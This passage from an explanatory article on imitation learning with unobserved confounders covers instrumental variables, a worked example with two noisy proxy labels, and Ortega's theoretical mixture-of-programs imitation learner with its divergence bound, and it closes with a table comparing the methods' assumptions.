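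An instrument does not reveal what only the demonstrator knew. If U were a warning sign that only the driver could see, the calculation would still give X = −C and omit the driver's response to the sign. Daqian Shao and colleagues (2025) allow for both confounders that the expert can observe and confounders that the expert cannot. Their learner uses the history to infer what the demonstrator knew, and uses older parts of the history as instruments to correct for noise that nobody saw.

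### Two labels with separate errors

A record may contain several unreliable measurements of θ, which statisticians call proxies. In the earlier game with closed lids, suppose the demonstrator opens the right box on 80% of turns. Two labels, V and W, also each mark the prize box correctly on 80% of turns. Their errors are unrelated, and the demonstrator ignores both labels. The record includes the labels but not the arrangement.

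The demonstrator finds the prize on 80% of the turns when they open box 1. Dividing those turns by label V gives:

| V marks | Success rate | W marks box 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 16/17 | 13/17 |
| Box 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Now look for two numbers, a for turns when W marks box 1 and b for turns when it marks box 2, whose average equals the success rate in both rows:

13/17 × a + 4/17 × b = 16/17

1/2 × a + 1/2 × b = 1/2

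The solution is a = 4/3 and b = −1/3. These are not probabilities. They are scores that cancel the errors in W. When the prize is in box 1, the average score is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1. When it is in box 2, the average is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. Over all turns, W marks each box half the time, so

P(prize | do(X = 1)) = 1/2 × 4/3 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2

The learner has worked out its true chance of a prize from a record that doesn't include the arrangement. This works only if the labels' errors are unrelated, the labels have at least as many values as θ, and the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes. If the demonstrator were perfect, both rows of the table would show a success rate of 1 and a share of 0.8 for W, which would leave one equation for two unknowns.

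In January 2026, researchers proposed a method that applies proxies to imitation learning when the recorded state contains measurement errors.

### A mixture of every computable explanation

Methods that infer or correct for a hidden variable require an engineer to know something about it, such as how many values it has or how long it lasts. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) instead describes a theoretical learner that starts with every explanation a computer program could express. The paper extends Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which covers passive sequences, to interactions.

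Each program p generates complete interactions, including the actions as well as the responses. Its starting weight w(p) can be 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs receive more weight. After each step, the learner updates the weights:

new weight of p ∝ old weight of p × P_p(yₜ | history, xₜ)

A program gains weight only by predicting the world's responses well, since the learner's own actions never count as evidence. To act, the learner draws a program according to the weights and takes the action that program would generate next.

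The update rule can't distinguish between two programs that predict the same responses but recommend different actions, because the learner's own actions don't count as evidence. So the learner has to get its evidence about how to act from watching others.

Ortega therefore assumes that whenever an action is due, a coin toss, possibly biased, decides whether the world shows the action or the learner has to supply it. In a version for general readers, Ortega compares this to a cooking lesson in which the chef sometimes demonstrates the next step and sometimes waits for the student, who can't tell in advance which it will be. A step that the chef demonstrates is part of what the world produces, so the learner may use it as evidence.

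Let Dₜ be the divergence between the action the world would have produced, given the visible history, and the learner's own choice. Ortega proves that the expected total over an endless interaction is finite:

Σ_t E[Dₜ] ≤ r × ln(1 / w)

Here w is the starting weight of the program that generates the world, and r is the highest odds, at any step, that the learner has to act. The proof has two parts. First, the mixture contains the true program with weight w, so its predictions of everything the world produces, including the demonstrated actions, can be worse than the true program's by at most ln(1/w) in total. Second, before each coin toss, the expected divergence is the same whichever way the coin lands, so the total expected divergence on the learner's turns is at most r times the total on the demonstrated turns.

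If the true program has 100 bits, ln(1/w) is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. If the coin is fair and the visible history always determines the right action, the learner makes at most about 69 mistakes on average, however long the interaction lasts. If the learner must supply 90% of the actions, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 624.

The learner's original problem was that the history did not determine the right action. In the prize-or-frog game, a learner that opens each box half the time has a divergence of zero and avoids self-delusion about the result, but it still finds a frog on half its turns.

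Ortega makes the demanding assumption that the learner can draw samples from the mixture, which no program can compute. Any learner that a computer can run fails in some computable world. If a learner succeeds in every world whose program is up to a certain length, the length of its own program must grow at least in proportion to that limit.

The coin toss is also very different from ordinary imitation learning, where all the demonstrations come first and the learner acts afterwards, so the proof is not guaranteed to apply there. The result can fail if the demonstrations cover easy cases and the learner is left with hard ones, or if the learner can tell whose turn it is. Ortega also notes that the bound does not guarantee high reward or safety.

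### What each method requires

In the last column, "world" means that the learner has to practise in the environment or a simulator.

| Method | What has to hold | Interaction during training |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a command | Context and command together screen off the intention, and the source of commands stays the same | None |
| Limiting the demonstrator | The demonstrator acts only on what the learner also observes | None |
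| Counterfactual teaching | A teacher knows the intention and can respond to the learner's own history | World and teacher |
| Variational inference | The intention is constant within a run and affects how the world responds | World |
| IDIL | The possible intentions are known and don't affect how the world responds | World |
| Past states as instruments | Old states are unrelated to the current disturbance and affect the action only through the context | None for one version, a simulator for the other |
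| Proxies | Measurement errors are unrelated, and the demonstrator sometimes errs | None |
| Mixture of all programs | The world is computable, computing power is unlimited, and turns are random | World and demonstrator |
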